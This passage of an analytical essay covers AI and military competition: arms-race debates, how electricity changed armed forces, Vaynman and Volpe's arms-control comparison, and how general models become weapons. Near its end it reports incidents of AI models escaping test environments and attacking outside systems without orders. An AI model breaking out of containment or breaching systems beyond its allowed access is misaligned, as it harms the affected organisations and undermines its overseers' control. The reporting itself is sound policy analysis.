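Kot applies this to American policy since the 1990s. Chinese reforms gave companies more independence, and American officials became more confident that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under Xi Jinping, China pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian companies into military work, and the Communist Party tightened its control over businesses. The United States first blacklisted more companies and then, in 2022, restricted exports to the whole country.

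The main numerical evidence comes from the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Kot counted 132 Chinese entries connected with military use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. About two-thirds of all Chinese entries added in that period were connected with military use.

These are the reasons officials gave, but "military use" is also a convenient legal ground for restricting a competitor, and officials sometimes struggled to defend it. The Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of Chinese military companies. Xiaomi sued, a judge temporarily blocked the listing, and the department removed the company in 2021. Kot notes that the original case against Huawei was mainly about sanctions on Iran, and that the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks.

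Kot acknowledges that the thesis covers a single case and leaves out how China sees the United States, where private companies are also deeply involved in defence. The thesis also does not easily explain the relaxation of January 2026, when the United States became more willing to sell powerful chips to Chinese companies even though they had not become visibly more independent of the state. Distrust of China's system helps explain why the controls cover the whole country, but commercial pressure seems to have had more influence on how strict they were in 2026.

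## The argument that AI resembles an engine more than a bomb, 2018 to 2023

The American officials who restricted AI chips in 2022 believed that a lead in AI could bring a military lead. Politicians and executives had been saying so for years. In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and talk of an AI arms race soon became common. Several scholars replied that "arms race" was the wrong term for competition over this kind of technology.

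### What kind of technology AI is

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity. Unlike a missile, which engineers design to do damage, AI can be built into many other technologies. Software that recognises images can label holiday photographs, and the US military's Project Maven uses the same kind of software to search drone video. A weapon platform with AI may not look different from one without it. A pilot on the ground flies the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and a version that flew itself would differ only in its software.

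Horowitz still thought AI could change the balance of power, in one of two ways. If armed forces can use commercial algorithms with few changes, many countries will copy them and no lead will last long. But the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, may have no civilian counterpart. Rivals would find these hard to copy, so the first country to adopt them could stay ahead. He expected a security dilemma either way, because governments can't measure a rival's progress in software as easily as they can watch it build an aircraft carrier, and so tend to assume the worst.

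His article dealt only with narrow AI, systems that do a single task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The engine comparison fits the general models of 2026, which do far more, at least as well, but his forecasts about narrow systems may not apply to them. He noted that a race to artificial general intelligence could have a finish line if the winner could lock in its lead, though he thought this unlikely.

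Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to the term "arms race". In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, Mecklin (2019) quotes her argument that technological competition across whole economies and in warfare "is not really an arms race". She warned that military language could lead governments to adopt policies that made conflict more likely.

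Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, made the argument most fully in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He argued that AI is not a weapon, that states were spending too little on military AI for an arms race, and that they should work on other dangers instead. Each claim needs its own evidence. The combustion engine was not a weapon either, yet governments in the 1930s competed to build bombers with it, so Scharre needed spending figures as well as a description of the technology.

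### What states were spending

Scharre used Wallace's test, under which both sides in an arms race increase military spending by more than 10 percent a year. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

Wallace asked about growth in total military spending, while this figure measures only AI's share of it. But such a small share limits how much AI could add to the total. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending every year from 2020 and left everything else unchanged, its total budget would have grown by 0.7 percent in the first year. Annual growth would not have reached 10 percent until the fifth year, when AI would have cost $160 billion.

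American officials talked about AI much more than they spent on it. Horowitz gives the example of the US Navy, which tested a drone that could land itself on an aircraft carrier and might have led to an advanced armed version. But the navy chose to buy a refuelling drone to support piloted aircraft. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Five times Bloomberg's figure would still have been about 3.5 percent of the budget.

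In October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was about 1 percent, which was "not even a priority". He was relying on Bloomberg's work from a couple of years earlier, so this was not new evidence. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of its total request. That sum covers drones and uncrewed boats as well as software, so it is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's estimate.

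Total military spending may be a better reason to reconsider Scharre's conclusion. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before. That increase would easily exceed Wallace's threshold, but it would have to pay for much more than AI. China's official military budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, although many analysts think it leaves out some spending. On the official figures, only the United States would be in an arms race by Wallace's definition.

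Private investment in AI is much larger than military spending on it. Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), also by Horowitz, reports that companies in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Scharre argued that counting this money would make the competition look even less like an arms race, because most of it did not go into weapons. That is reasonable if armed forces need years to adapt commercial AI for military use. If they can adapt it quickly, private investment adds to what a country could soon deploy, and a rival has some reason to count it.

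### The dangers Scharre thought more serious

Scharre thought that competition over military AI could leave every country worse off even without an arms race. One danger was that if one side's machines reacted faster than people can, its rivals might feel they had to automate too, until commanders could no longer control how a war escalated or stop it. He compared this to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a war. Scharre conceded that competition in speed resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey each evolve to outrun the other and neither gains.

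He also worried that armed forces would hurry AI into service before it was safe, as they had done with other technologies. Under pressure to meet deadlines, the developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused an Osprey to crash, killing 19 people. In 2019 the research organisation RAND judged that the Pentagon's methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it was safe.

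Scharre recommended thorough testing, human control over combat, some openness between rivals about how they test their systems, and joint declarations where possible. This advice would be just as sound during an arms race. He also asked officials to stop saying they were in one, because saying so might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. Horowitz was less worried about such language. He thought comparing AI to the space race, though imprecise, could be useful if it made the American government act.

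### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe examined in detail how an earlier general-purpose technology, electricity, had affected military power, which none of these articles did. Their study also supplied the criteria for such technologies at the start of this account. They proposed that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many applications at once, that its largest effects come late, and that much of its influence comes through wider economic productivity. They also expected it to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

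Electricity had a wide range of military uses, from searchlights to the central control of naval guns, though not the ones people expected. One writer predicted in 1896 that electric rays of destruction would revolutionise war, but electricity proved far more useful for communication. In the First World War, for example, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines.

The effects also came late. Even the leading armed forces did not widely adopt the main electrical innovations until just before the First World War, and others took until the 1920s or later. Radar became important only in the 1940s. Resistance within the armed forces caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships.

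The evidence for electricity's effect through the economy is weaker. Factories with electric motors could mass-produce weapons, and in the Second World War the United States built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had a larger economy than either country and factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers, so electricity can explain only part of the difference.

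Armed forces depended on civilian industry for skills as well as equipment. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private firms paid about $100 for similar skills. The army had preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but civilian power companies were moving to alternating current. Running a separate system became so expensive that the army eventually switched to alternating current as well.

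Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. The British armed forces could recruit from a large electrical industry and had good wireless communications in the First World War. Russia's army had supported electrical research and trained specialists, and its electric mines had damaged two British ships as early as the Crimean War. But Russian firms had to import parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the First World War cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and captured about 100,000 men.

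Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, so its weak electrical industry might not be the real explanation. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses. Russia did better with these. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. A small group of specialists could operate submarines well, but electrifying an army took skilled people throughout the country.

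### What a single historical case can show

The comparison with submarines makes it less likely that poverty or a backward military culture alone caused Russia's trouble with electricity, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Sinkings depend on how many enemy ships pass by, and Russia's generals at Tannenberg made serious mistakes that had nothing to do with telephones.

Electricity was also a fairly easy test for the theory. Economists developed the idea of a general-purpose technology partly by studying how slowly electricity raised productivity in factories, so it is not very surprising that armies also took a long time to benefit from it. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. This one counts against the view that general-purpose technologies always help weaker countries catch up, because it shows that they can reinforce an existing military advantage, but it cannot show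 how often they do.

The history of combustion engines, which resembles that of AI in some ways, suggests that a general capability can spread slowly for decades and still lead quickly to a particular weapon once a war makes that weapon urgent. Armies took decades to rely on lorries, yet Britain had tanks in battle within two years of Swinton's proposal.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to advances in the early 2010s in deep learning, a method that trains layered networks on large amounts of data. If AI took as long as electricity did, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They contrast this with articles that expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years. But AI and electricity differ in many ways, and the 2050s estimate applies one historical interval to a new technology.

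### Why Ding puts spread before invention

Ding extended the argument to whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than by inventing it, whereas many scholars thought that a country rose by dominating new industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools across more industries and became more productive. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies made wider use of computers.

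Ding argues that spreading a technology takes many competent engineers, while a few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent it. Britain trained many of its mechanics at evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and the United States later trained programmers through computer science degrees. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. He also thinks American officials worry too much about China obtaining the newest inventions, and that turning away Chinese students would reduce the supply of engineers the United States needs.

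Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated Jeffrey Ding's book with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Daniel Drezner objected that Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and because politicians have little reason to prepare for a shift in power that is decades away. Ding replied that researchers can get an early indication by counting the fields whose patents mention a technology.

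David Kang thought that Japan never had much chance of overtaking the United States because its population was so much smaller, whereas China has about four times as many people as the United States. Ding answered that economic size and efficiency matter more than population. Japan's economy peaked at 71 percent of the size of America's, while China's was about 65 percent in 2025. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few cases.

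Scharre has come to a similar view of armed forces. He told Rodriguez that the United States and China were in "a contest of adoption", which the side that found better ways to use AI would win. He thought the US military was at least five and perhaps ten years behind the leading AI companies. If so, an American laboratory's lead of six or twelve months over a Chinese one would make little difference.

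### How far AI had spread by 2026

By late 2026 AI was widely used, but mostly in shallow ways. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Fortune reported Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses used AI, as did more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before.

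Electricity spread more slowly at a comparable stage. In 1899, about 17 years after the first commercial power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. However, that figure measures electricity's share of the power used, while the Census figure counts any business that uses AI for any purpose. Ding and Dafoe would not count one dynamo as adoption, so by the same standard an occasional question to a chatbot should not count. McKinsey's result is the better test, and it fits Ding and Dafoe's prediction of a long delay between first use and large economic effects.

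Armed forces do not publish comparable figures, so Scharre's estimate of a five-to-ten-year lag is an informed guess about one country. War may shorten the lag. Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front by 2025, though Scharre said people still controlled most of them remotely.

AI may also spread faster than electricity because most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use it, whereas factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings. Nielsen argues in *How Big Is AI?* that AI can speed up its own adoption by teaching workers to use it and redesigning their work. He accepts that large companies and government agencies may still take years to adapt. In the debate over Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised the possibility that AI could spread by replacing workers, who would then not need to learn to use it.

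AI's use in research is a more serious problem for Ding's theory. Unlike an electric motor, AI can help develop its successor. A laboratory six months ahead might then extend its lead instead of losing it to imitators, and invention would matter more than it did with electricity. Armed forces would still have to test the results, buy equipment and retrain people, so a rapidly growing lead in the laboratory might take years to become a military one. Ding and Dafoe's warning against confusing rapid progress with rapid adoption would still apply, but their date in the 2050s could be much too late.

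### Arms races in particular applications

Particular uses of AI can be the object of an arms race even if AI as a whole is not. Horowitz wrote in Foreign Policy, a few months after his longer article, that there would be "many AI arms races" as countries developed algorithms for particular tasks. He considered this consistent with his comparison of AI to the engine. The Dutch peace organisation PAX went further in a 2019 report on autonomous weapons. Waddell (2019), in *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, quotes its finding of "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race" and lists seven countries that were giving computers a growing role in decisions to kill.

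Scharre's spending test could easily miss such a race. Battleships were so expensive that competition over them affected the whole British naval budget before 1914. Small drones and software are cheap, so two countries could double their stocks every year for several years without much effect on total military spending. To detect this kind of race, researchers would have to count particular systems and check whether each country was reacting to the other. PAX's evidence that several countries were developing similar weapons does not by itself show that they were reacting to each other, since each might be adopting a useful technology for its own reasons.

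### Racing because others seem to be racing

Governments can behave as if they were in a race without meeting Wallace's definition of one. In Foreign Affairs (2019), Scharre argued that the main danger for each country was the perception of a race, which could lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. This would resemble the earlier example of two countries that mistakenly counted each other's factories as arms and began a real build-up in response.

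This makes Roff's and Scharre's warnings about language more important, but it also limits what a better definition can achieve. An American official who accepted that AI was like an engine would still have to consider how Chinese officials saw it, and they would have to consider how Americans saw it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, took the opposite view from Scharre when he ordered the military to adopt AI more widely. According to Lawfare, he said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI systems not doing what people intend).

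## A comparison of twenty-four armament technologies, 2023

Governments that think they are in a race could agree to slow down together, but each would want to check that the others were complying. How hard that is depends partly on the technology. To find out how much, Vaynman and Volpe compared twenty-four technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution, from machine guns to satellites, and asked whether states had managed to limit each one. AI was not among the twenty-four, but they ended by predicting that attempts to control it by treaty would fail.

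### Why inspectors can see both too little and too much

An arms control agreement has to give each government enough information to catch cheating. The same information may help a rival win a war or copy a product. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology's distinguishability and integration affect both sides of this trade-off.

The comparison bases distinguishability on appearance, development, deployment and speed of conversion. Cheating is harder to detect when military and civilian technologies are hard to tell apart. For example, the nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless liquids, and a drug company's equipment can also grow germs for weapons. Torpedoes, by contrast, come from specialised military factories.

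High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the country that admits them. The study's codebook measures integration by how many different tasks the technology performs and how cheaply users can adopt it, with separate scores for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories to check that none were being built there. The inspectors would also learn how many military drones of every kind the country could produce in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop production. They might also learn trade secrets about motors and batteries.

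The two measures give four combinations. The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expected of each and how many historical episodes they put there.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes) | Agreement possible if states keep inspections few or limited (16 episodes) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible if states accept intrusive inspections or ban only a few activities (6 episodes) | A "dead zone", where states need inspections but cannot afford them (5 episodes) |

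There are 29 episodes because five of the technologies changed category and count twice. Military drones, for example, are classed as easy to tell apart from civilian ones until 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and as hard to tell apart after that. Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had not missed any weapon that states had limited. They also looked for failed negotiations and read what officials had written in private about inspections.

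### What states agreed to

Long-range rockets after 1970 and satellites before 1970 both had narrow uses and were easy to classify. The rockets led to the missile treaties described earlier, and the satellites led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspecting satellites there. Early satellites did so little that an American analyst could usually work out a Soviet satellite's job from its orbit and radio signals. American officials also thought that the Soviet Union would struggle to hide bombs in orbit. Neither superpower had much reason to put them there anyway, since missiles on the ground could deliver the same warheads more cheaply. Another reason the Americans did not ask to inspect launches was that the Soviet Union might then have asked to inspect the launches of American spy satellites.

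Where a technology was hard to classify but narrow in use, states sometimes banned only what everyone could observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical and biological weapons in war but not making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the weapons themselves and allowed inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets, but eventually accepted inspections because governments already regulated them heavily and their older processes held few valuable secrets. Nuclear safeguards also belong in this group. The other three episodes (firearms before the mid-nineteenth century, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles) produced no agreement.

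The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. It produced one major treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in the early 2000s. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes that failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, but argues that the nature of the technology made the politics harder. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996. Russia later proposed treaties several times at the United Nations, and the United States opposed them.

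The sixteen episodes that combine easy classification with widespread use include most conventional weapons, such as tanks, artillery, aircraft and warships. States limited many of these weapons, either without inspectors or with inspectors who could go only to certain places. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors could check incoming weapons only at named ports of entry. The most ambitious agreement in this group was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990, which allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft each but did not limit engines. Inspectors counted the tanks and aircraft at military sites, under limits on where they could go and for how long.

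### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The interwar treaties limiting battleships are the clearest example of arms control succeeding without inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain keep 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited aircraft carriers. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships and submarines.

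Governments used their own intelligence services and naval attachés to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe explain that this was enough because battleships were easy to spot and to tell apart from cargo ships. A battleship had huge guns and thick armour, and took years to build in plain sight. Cargo ships were slower and simpler, and came from yards that used cheaper methods. Foreign inspectors inside the naval yards would also have learned about many other ships, so both sides had good reason to do without inspections.

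The negotiators worried that merchant ships would be converted into warships. The Washington treaty allowed shipowners to strengthen a merchant ship's decks to carry guns of up to six inches, but banned any other peacetime preparations for conversion. The line between merchant ships and warships was much easier to draw than the one between airliners and bombers, because no merchant ship could become a battleship.

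A warship was easier to recognise than to weigh. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so navies competed in building "treaty cruisers" of exactly that size, although some Italian and Japanese ones were well over it. The British found out about one of these, the Italian *Gorizia*, when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Nobody could have hidden an extra battleship, though, and an extra thousand tons was a minor advantage.

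Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaties, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. While they lasted, they saved all five countries a great deal of money. The treaties could work without inspectors because battleships were easy to recognise, but governments signed them mainly to save money after an expensive war.

### The anti-satellite talks of 1978 to 1989

The longest failure in the dead zone concerned anti-satellite weapons. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was testing a spacecraft that could approach a satellite and explode beside it. The Carter administration proposed a ban and opened talks in 1978.

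The talks ran into trouble because other spacecraft could do much the same thing. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown but would be able to meet satellites in orbit. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle. They could not work out how to let the Soviet Union verify that they would never use it as a weapon. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might have hidden weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

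The Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, and President Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, rejected them because compliance would be hard to verify. In 1984 the administration told Congress that the Soviet Union regularly docked spacecraft with its space stations and "under the guise of that activity" could develop craft to attack American satellites. Inspections might settle the question, but they would create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secret American space systems and could interfere with civilian uses. By then satellites guided ships and forces and carried much of the world's communications, so inspections could expose far more than in 1967. A third round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, ended the same way.

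The best evidence that technology mattered here is that the two governments reached agreements on other weapons. They signed the second SALT treaty on missiles in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and they banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Poor relations alone therefore cannot explain why they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

The Reagan years are weaker evidence than the Carter years, however. Carter's officials wanted a ban but could not see how to verify one. Reagan wanted to develop missile defences in space, and in 1985 an American fighter aircraft launched a missile that destroyed a satellite. Because his administration wanted such weapons, it had a motive to stress how difficult a ban would be to verify.

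The same confusion has since worsened. In 2018 a British-led project tested a net, and later a harpoon, to catch space debris. Either could also disable a working satellite.

### One engine, several answers

The combustion engine is not among the twenty-four technologies. Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components such as fuel pumps, enablers such as electricity, means of production such as machine tools, and anything that only moves supplies or carries messages.

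In an online appendix, they also coded twelve of the technologies they had excluded. All but stealth and communications came out as hard to classify and widely used, including combustion engines, electricity, railways, semiconductors and high-performance computers. No arms control treaty limits any of these ten, so adding them to the dead zone would have made the theory look stronger. They decided that this would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies anyway.

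Machines with engines get quite different codings from the engine itself, and from one another.

| | Military and civilian versions | Use | Limits in arms control treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion engine (excluded from the comparison) | Hard to tell apart | Widespread | None |
| Motor vehicle | Hard to tell apart | Widespread | None |
| Armoured vehicle | Easy to tell apart | Widespread in armies, narrow elsewhere | Several, including the 1990 treaty |
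| Aeroplane | Easy to tell apart | Widespread | Several, including the 1990 treaty |

Whether a technology can be controlled therefore depends on whether the term refers to the general capability or to a weapon made from it. This matches what happened in Germany after 1919, where Allied inspectors could identify tanks but argued for years about machine tools. Someone who coded only engines would have predicted that the 1990 treaty was impossible, and coding only tanks would have left out most of the inspectors' work.

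Vaynman and Volpe define nuclear technology more broadly than tanks. They include enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the technology hard to classify, whereas a finished bomb alone would be easy. If they had included tractor and engine factories in the coding for tanks, tanks would have been much harder to classify too. They had a sensible reason for the difference, since making fissile material is most of the work of building a bomb, while an engine is only one part of a tank. But it means that the codings for tanks and nuclear technology are not directly comparable.

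Motor vehicles are an awkward case for another reason. Vaynman and Volpe include them because an army or a militia can mount a gun on a pickup truck, and they count the absence of any treaty as strong support for their theory. But they describe no negotiations, and it is hard to see why states would have wanted any, which is the reason they gave for leaving out engines.

### How much weight the codings can bear

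Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology high or low on each measure, using their own reading of historical sources. They explain each score at length, so a reader can dispute it. Their score for aeroplanes is open to dispute. They rate aeroplanes high on distinguishability for the whole period from 1903 to 2020, on the grounds that combat aircraft have always had features that airliners lack. Yet delegates at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932 worried that airliners could be converted into bombers. The score fits the fighters and bombers of 1990 very well, but it hides the earlier years when the difficulty of separating civil from military aircraft complicated disarmament talks.

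Chemical technology and modern biotechnology both score low on distinguishability, low on military use and high on civilian use. According to the theory, governments care most about military secrets, which would put both among the technologies that states can control with intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe instead looked at the debates over each treaty to see whether military or commercial concerns had counted for more, and put chemicals with the controllable technologies and biotechnology in the dead zone. Both decisions are defensible, because biotechnology companies had more secrets to protect and fought harder against inspections. But a case classified by how its negotiations went is a weak test of a theory about how negotiations will go.

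The classification of chemicals affects the count. In the study, states reached a significant agreement in one of the five dead-zone episodes and in three of the six that were hard to classify but narrow in use. If chemicals were moved to the dead zone because of their wide civilian use, the figures would be two of six and two of five, which are similar rates. The dead zone would then also include the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the most intrusive inspection systems ever negotiated.

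Other causes can produce the same pattern. Vaynman and Volpe say that they are looking for the effect of technology with everything else held equal, and that the balance of power and domestic politics also matter. Their 29 episodes are too few to separate these causes statistically. Several of the agreements, such as the limits on airships after the First World War, were terms that victors imposed on a defeated country.

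The documents are more persuasive than the count. American officials wrote in the 1960s that they could not tell Soviet missiles from space rockets without inspections, and in 1984 that inspections in space would reveal too much. These are the two problems the theory describes, recorded by people who were dealing with them at the time. The documents are stronger evidence that the problems were real than that nothing else would have stopped an agreement.

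### Railways against nuclear weapons

Zeng (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*, sorts technologies by how far civilian needs and private companies drove their development. Railways score high, and Zeng calls armies' use of them to move and supply troops "militarization". Nuclear technology scores low because governments developed it in secret to make a bomb, which Zeng calls "weaponization".

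A railway strengthens a whole army, but rivals can soon build their own. In 1870 Prussia had nine railway lines to the French frontier and France had four. By 1913 France had sixteen and Germany thirteen, and the next year railways helped keep both armies supplied in the trenches. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, gave a few governments a lasting advantage and changed what a great war would mean. Zeng groups AI with railways, but adds that leaders may keep their advantage longer because AI depends on advanced chips.

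Zeng's idea of dual use is nearly the reverse of Vaynman and Volpe's. Zeng sees little dual-use potential in nuclear technology because its origins were military, whereas Vaynman and Volpe consider it a classic dual-use problem because power and weapons programmes need the same plants. Zeng's measure may help predict how quickly a technology will spread, but it is less useful to an inspector, who needs to know what a plant is doing now rather than who funded the original research.

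A scheme based on two examples also has trouble classifying technologies that fall between them. Combustion engines led to lorries, which served armies much as railways had, but also to tanks and bombers. Long-range rockets grew out of a military programme and then became the basis of a large commercial industry. AI could likewise both improve an army's supply system and control a new weapon, so grouping it with railways does not rule out its use in weapons.

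### Does the prediction about AI follow?

Vaynman and Volpe wrote that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They expected military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to the inner workings of each system. Governments would refuse that access because the same technology would be inside many other weapons and commercial products.

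Each step is plausible, but the argument treats AI as a general capability, while its historical cases are weapons and platforms. Vaynman and Volpe call AI an "enabling technology", the kind of technology they excluded. They left out information technology but included cyber weapons, and the same rule would exclude AI but include particular weapons that use it. Some of these weapons, such as a large armed drone, would be easy to recognise, but others, such as a small drone that could carry either a camera or a grenade, would not.

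Recognising a weapon as military may not be enough, however, because many proposed limits concern how much a weapon does without human control. Horowitz's example, the Reaper drone, would be just as plainly military if it flew itself, so the distinction between military and civilian use does not help with such limits. Superpower negotiators faced a similar difficulty over missiles with several warheads. The pessimism about AI could therefore be right even for weapons that score high on distinguishability.

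Five episodes are limited evidence for a word as strong as "insurmountable." Only space and biotechnology involved long negotiations over inspections, and biotechnology did produce a treaty, though a poor one. AI also depends on physical hardware as well as code. War on the Rocks notes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a lot of power and cooling, which makes it easier to monitor, although the same cluster may do both commercial and military work.

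Governments may also not want a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose one and stress how much power AI could give a state. If leaders agree with them, talks could fail even if inspection were easy, and the failure would look like evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument.

The prediction is most convincing for a treaty to limit AI in general, which would be rather like a treaty to limit engines, and less so for a ban on one kind of weapon. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a third possibility, which is to regulate what states do rather than what they own, as the Geneva Protocol did. States have taken some steps in this direction in space. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and that December 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on others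 to do the same, though Russia and China voted against it. A destructive test leaves debris that other countries can track, so they can detect it without inspecting spacecraft. But governments learn of a violation only afterwards, which is tolerable for a test and much less so for an attack.

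## How general AI models become military and cyber capabilities, 2022 to 2026

Whether governments could limit particular AI weapons, as they once limited tanks and battleships, depends partly on how much somebody has to add to a general model before it can do harm. This question became practical after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and companies began to sell single models for thousands of jobs. An attacker needs to add very little to such a model to break into computers, but much more to make an armed drone, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon.

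### From a trained model to a working system

Developers first train a model to predict text. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to fragments of words), and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average loss

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of words in the training text and p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a 5 percent chance has a loss of 3.0 on that word, and one that gave it 50 percent has a loss of 0.7. To predict physics textbooks and computer programs well, a model has to pick up some physics and some programming. Nobody has to choose between civilian and military purposes at this stage.

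Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for solving problems that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in code can help a programmer fix them or an intruder exploit them.

Next, developers or customers connect the model to other software to make an agent, a system that can run commands, read the results and continue until it finishes a task. Customers may also add their own data, such as a company's manuals or an army's intelligence reports. Finally, somebody gives the agent a job and access to real computers or machines.

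*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how easily outsiders could tell civilian from military work at each stage of AI development. They can learn little from data, algorithms and computing power, because the same computers can run climate models or military simulations, though Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising of the three to monitor. They can also learn little from the finished model, since a model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports. The best clues come from converting the model to military use, which takes military research, special hardware, testing, and making the system work with existing defence equipment. Outsiders have more to notice if this conversion is slow and expensive.

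| Use | What somebody has to add to a general model | What outsiders might notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Software tools, a target and a way into its network | Very little |
| Armed drone | Airframe, sensors, explosives, operators and doctrine | Factories, test flights and exercises |
| Biological weapon | Biological material, skilled laboratory work, production and delivery | Little, because ordinary laboratories look similar |
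| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material, skilled engineers and a missile or aircraft | Large plants and unusual purchases |

Under Vaynman and Volpe's definition, a hacking agent becomes a weapon only when somebody directs it at an enemy's computers. This can take minutes and require no change to the model. Gupta and Reddie's definition also covers systems that someone could use for harm immediately or after trivial changes, so it would include the agent as soon as it had the necessary skill and tools.

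Both definitions assume that somebody means to do harm. In 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. DW reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken out and breached an organisation's systems. Nobody had ordered these attacks, so they are closer to industrial accidents than to acts of war, although a truck engine cannot leave a test and attack a target on its own.

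### One model under two names

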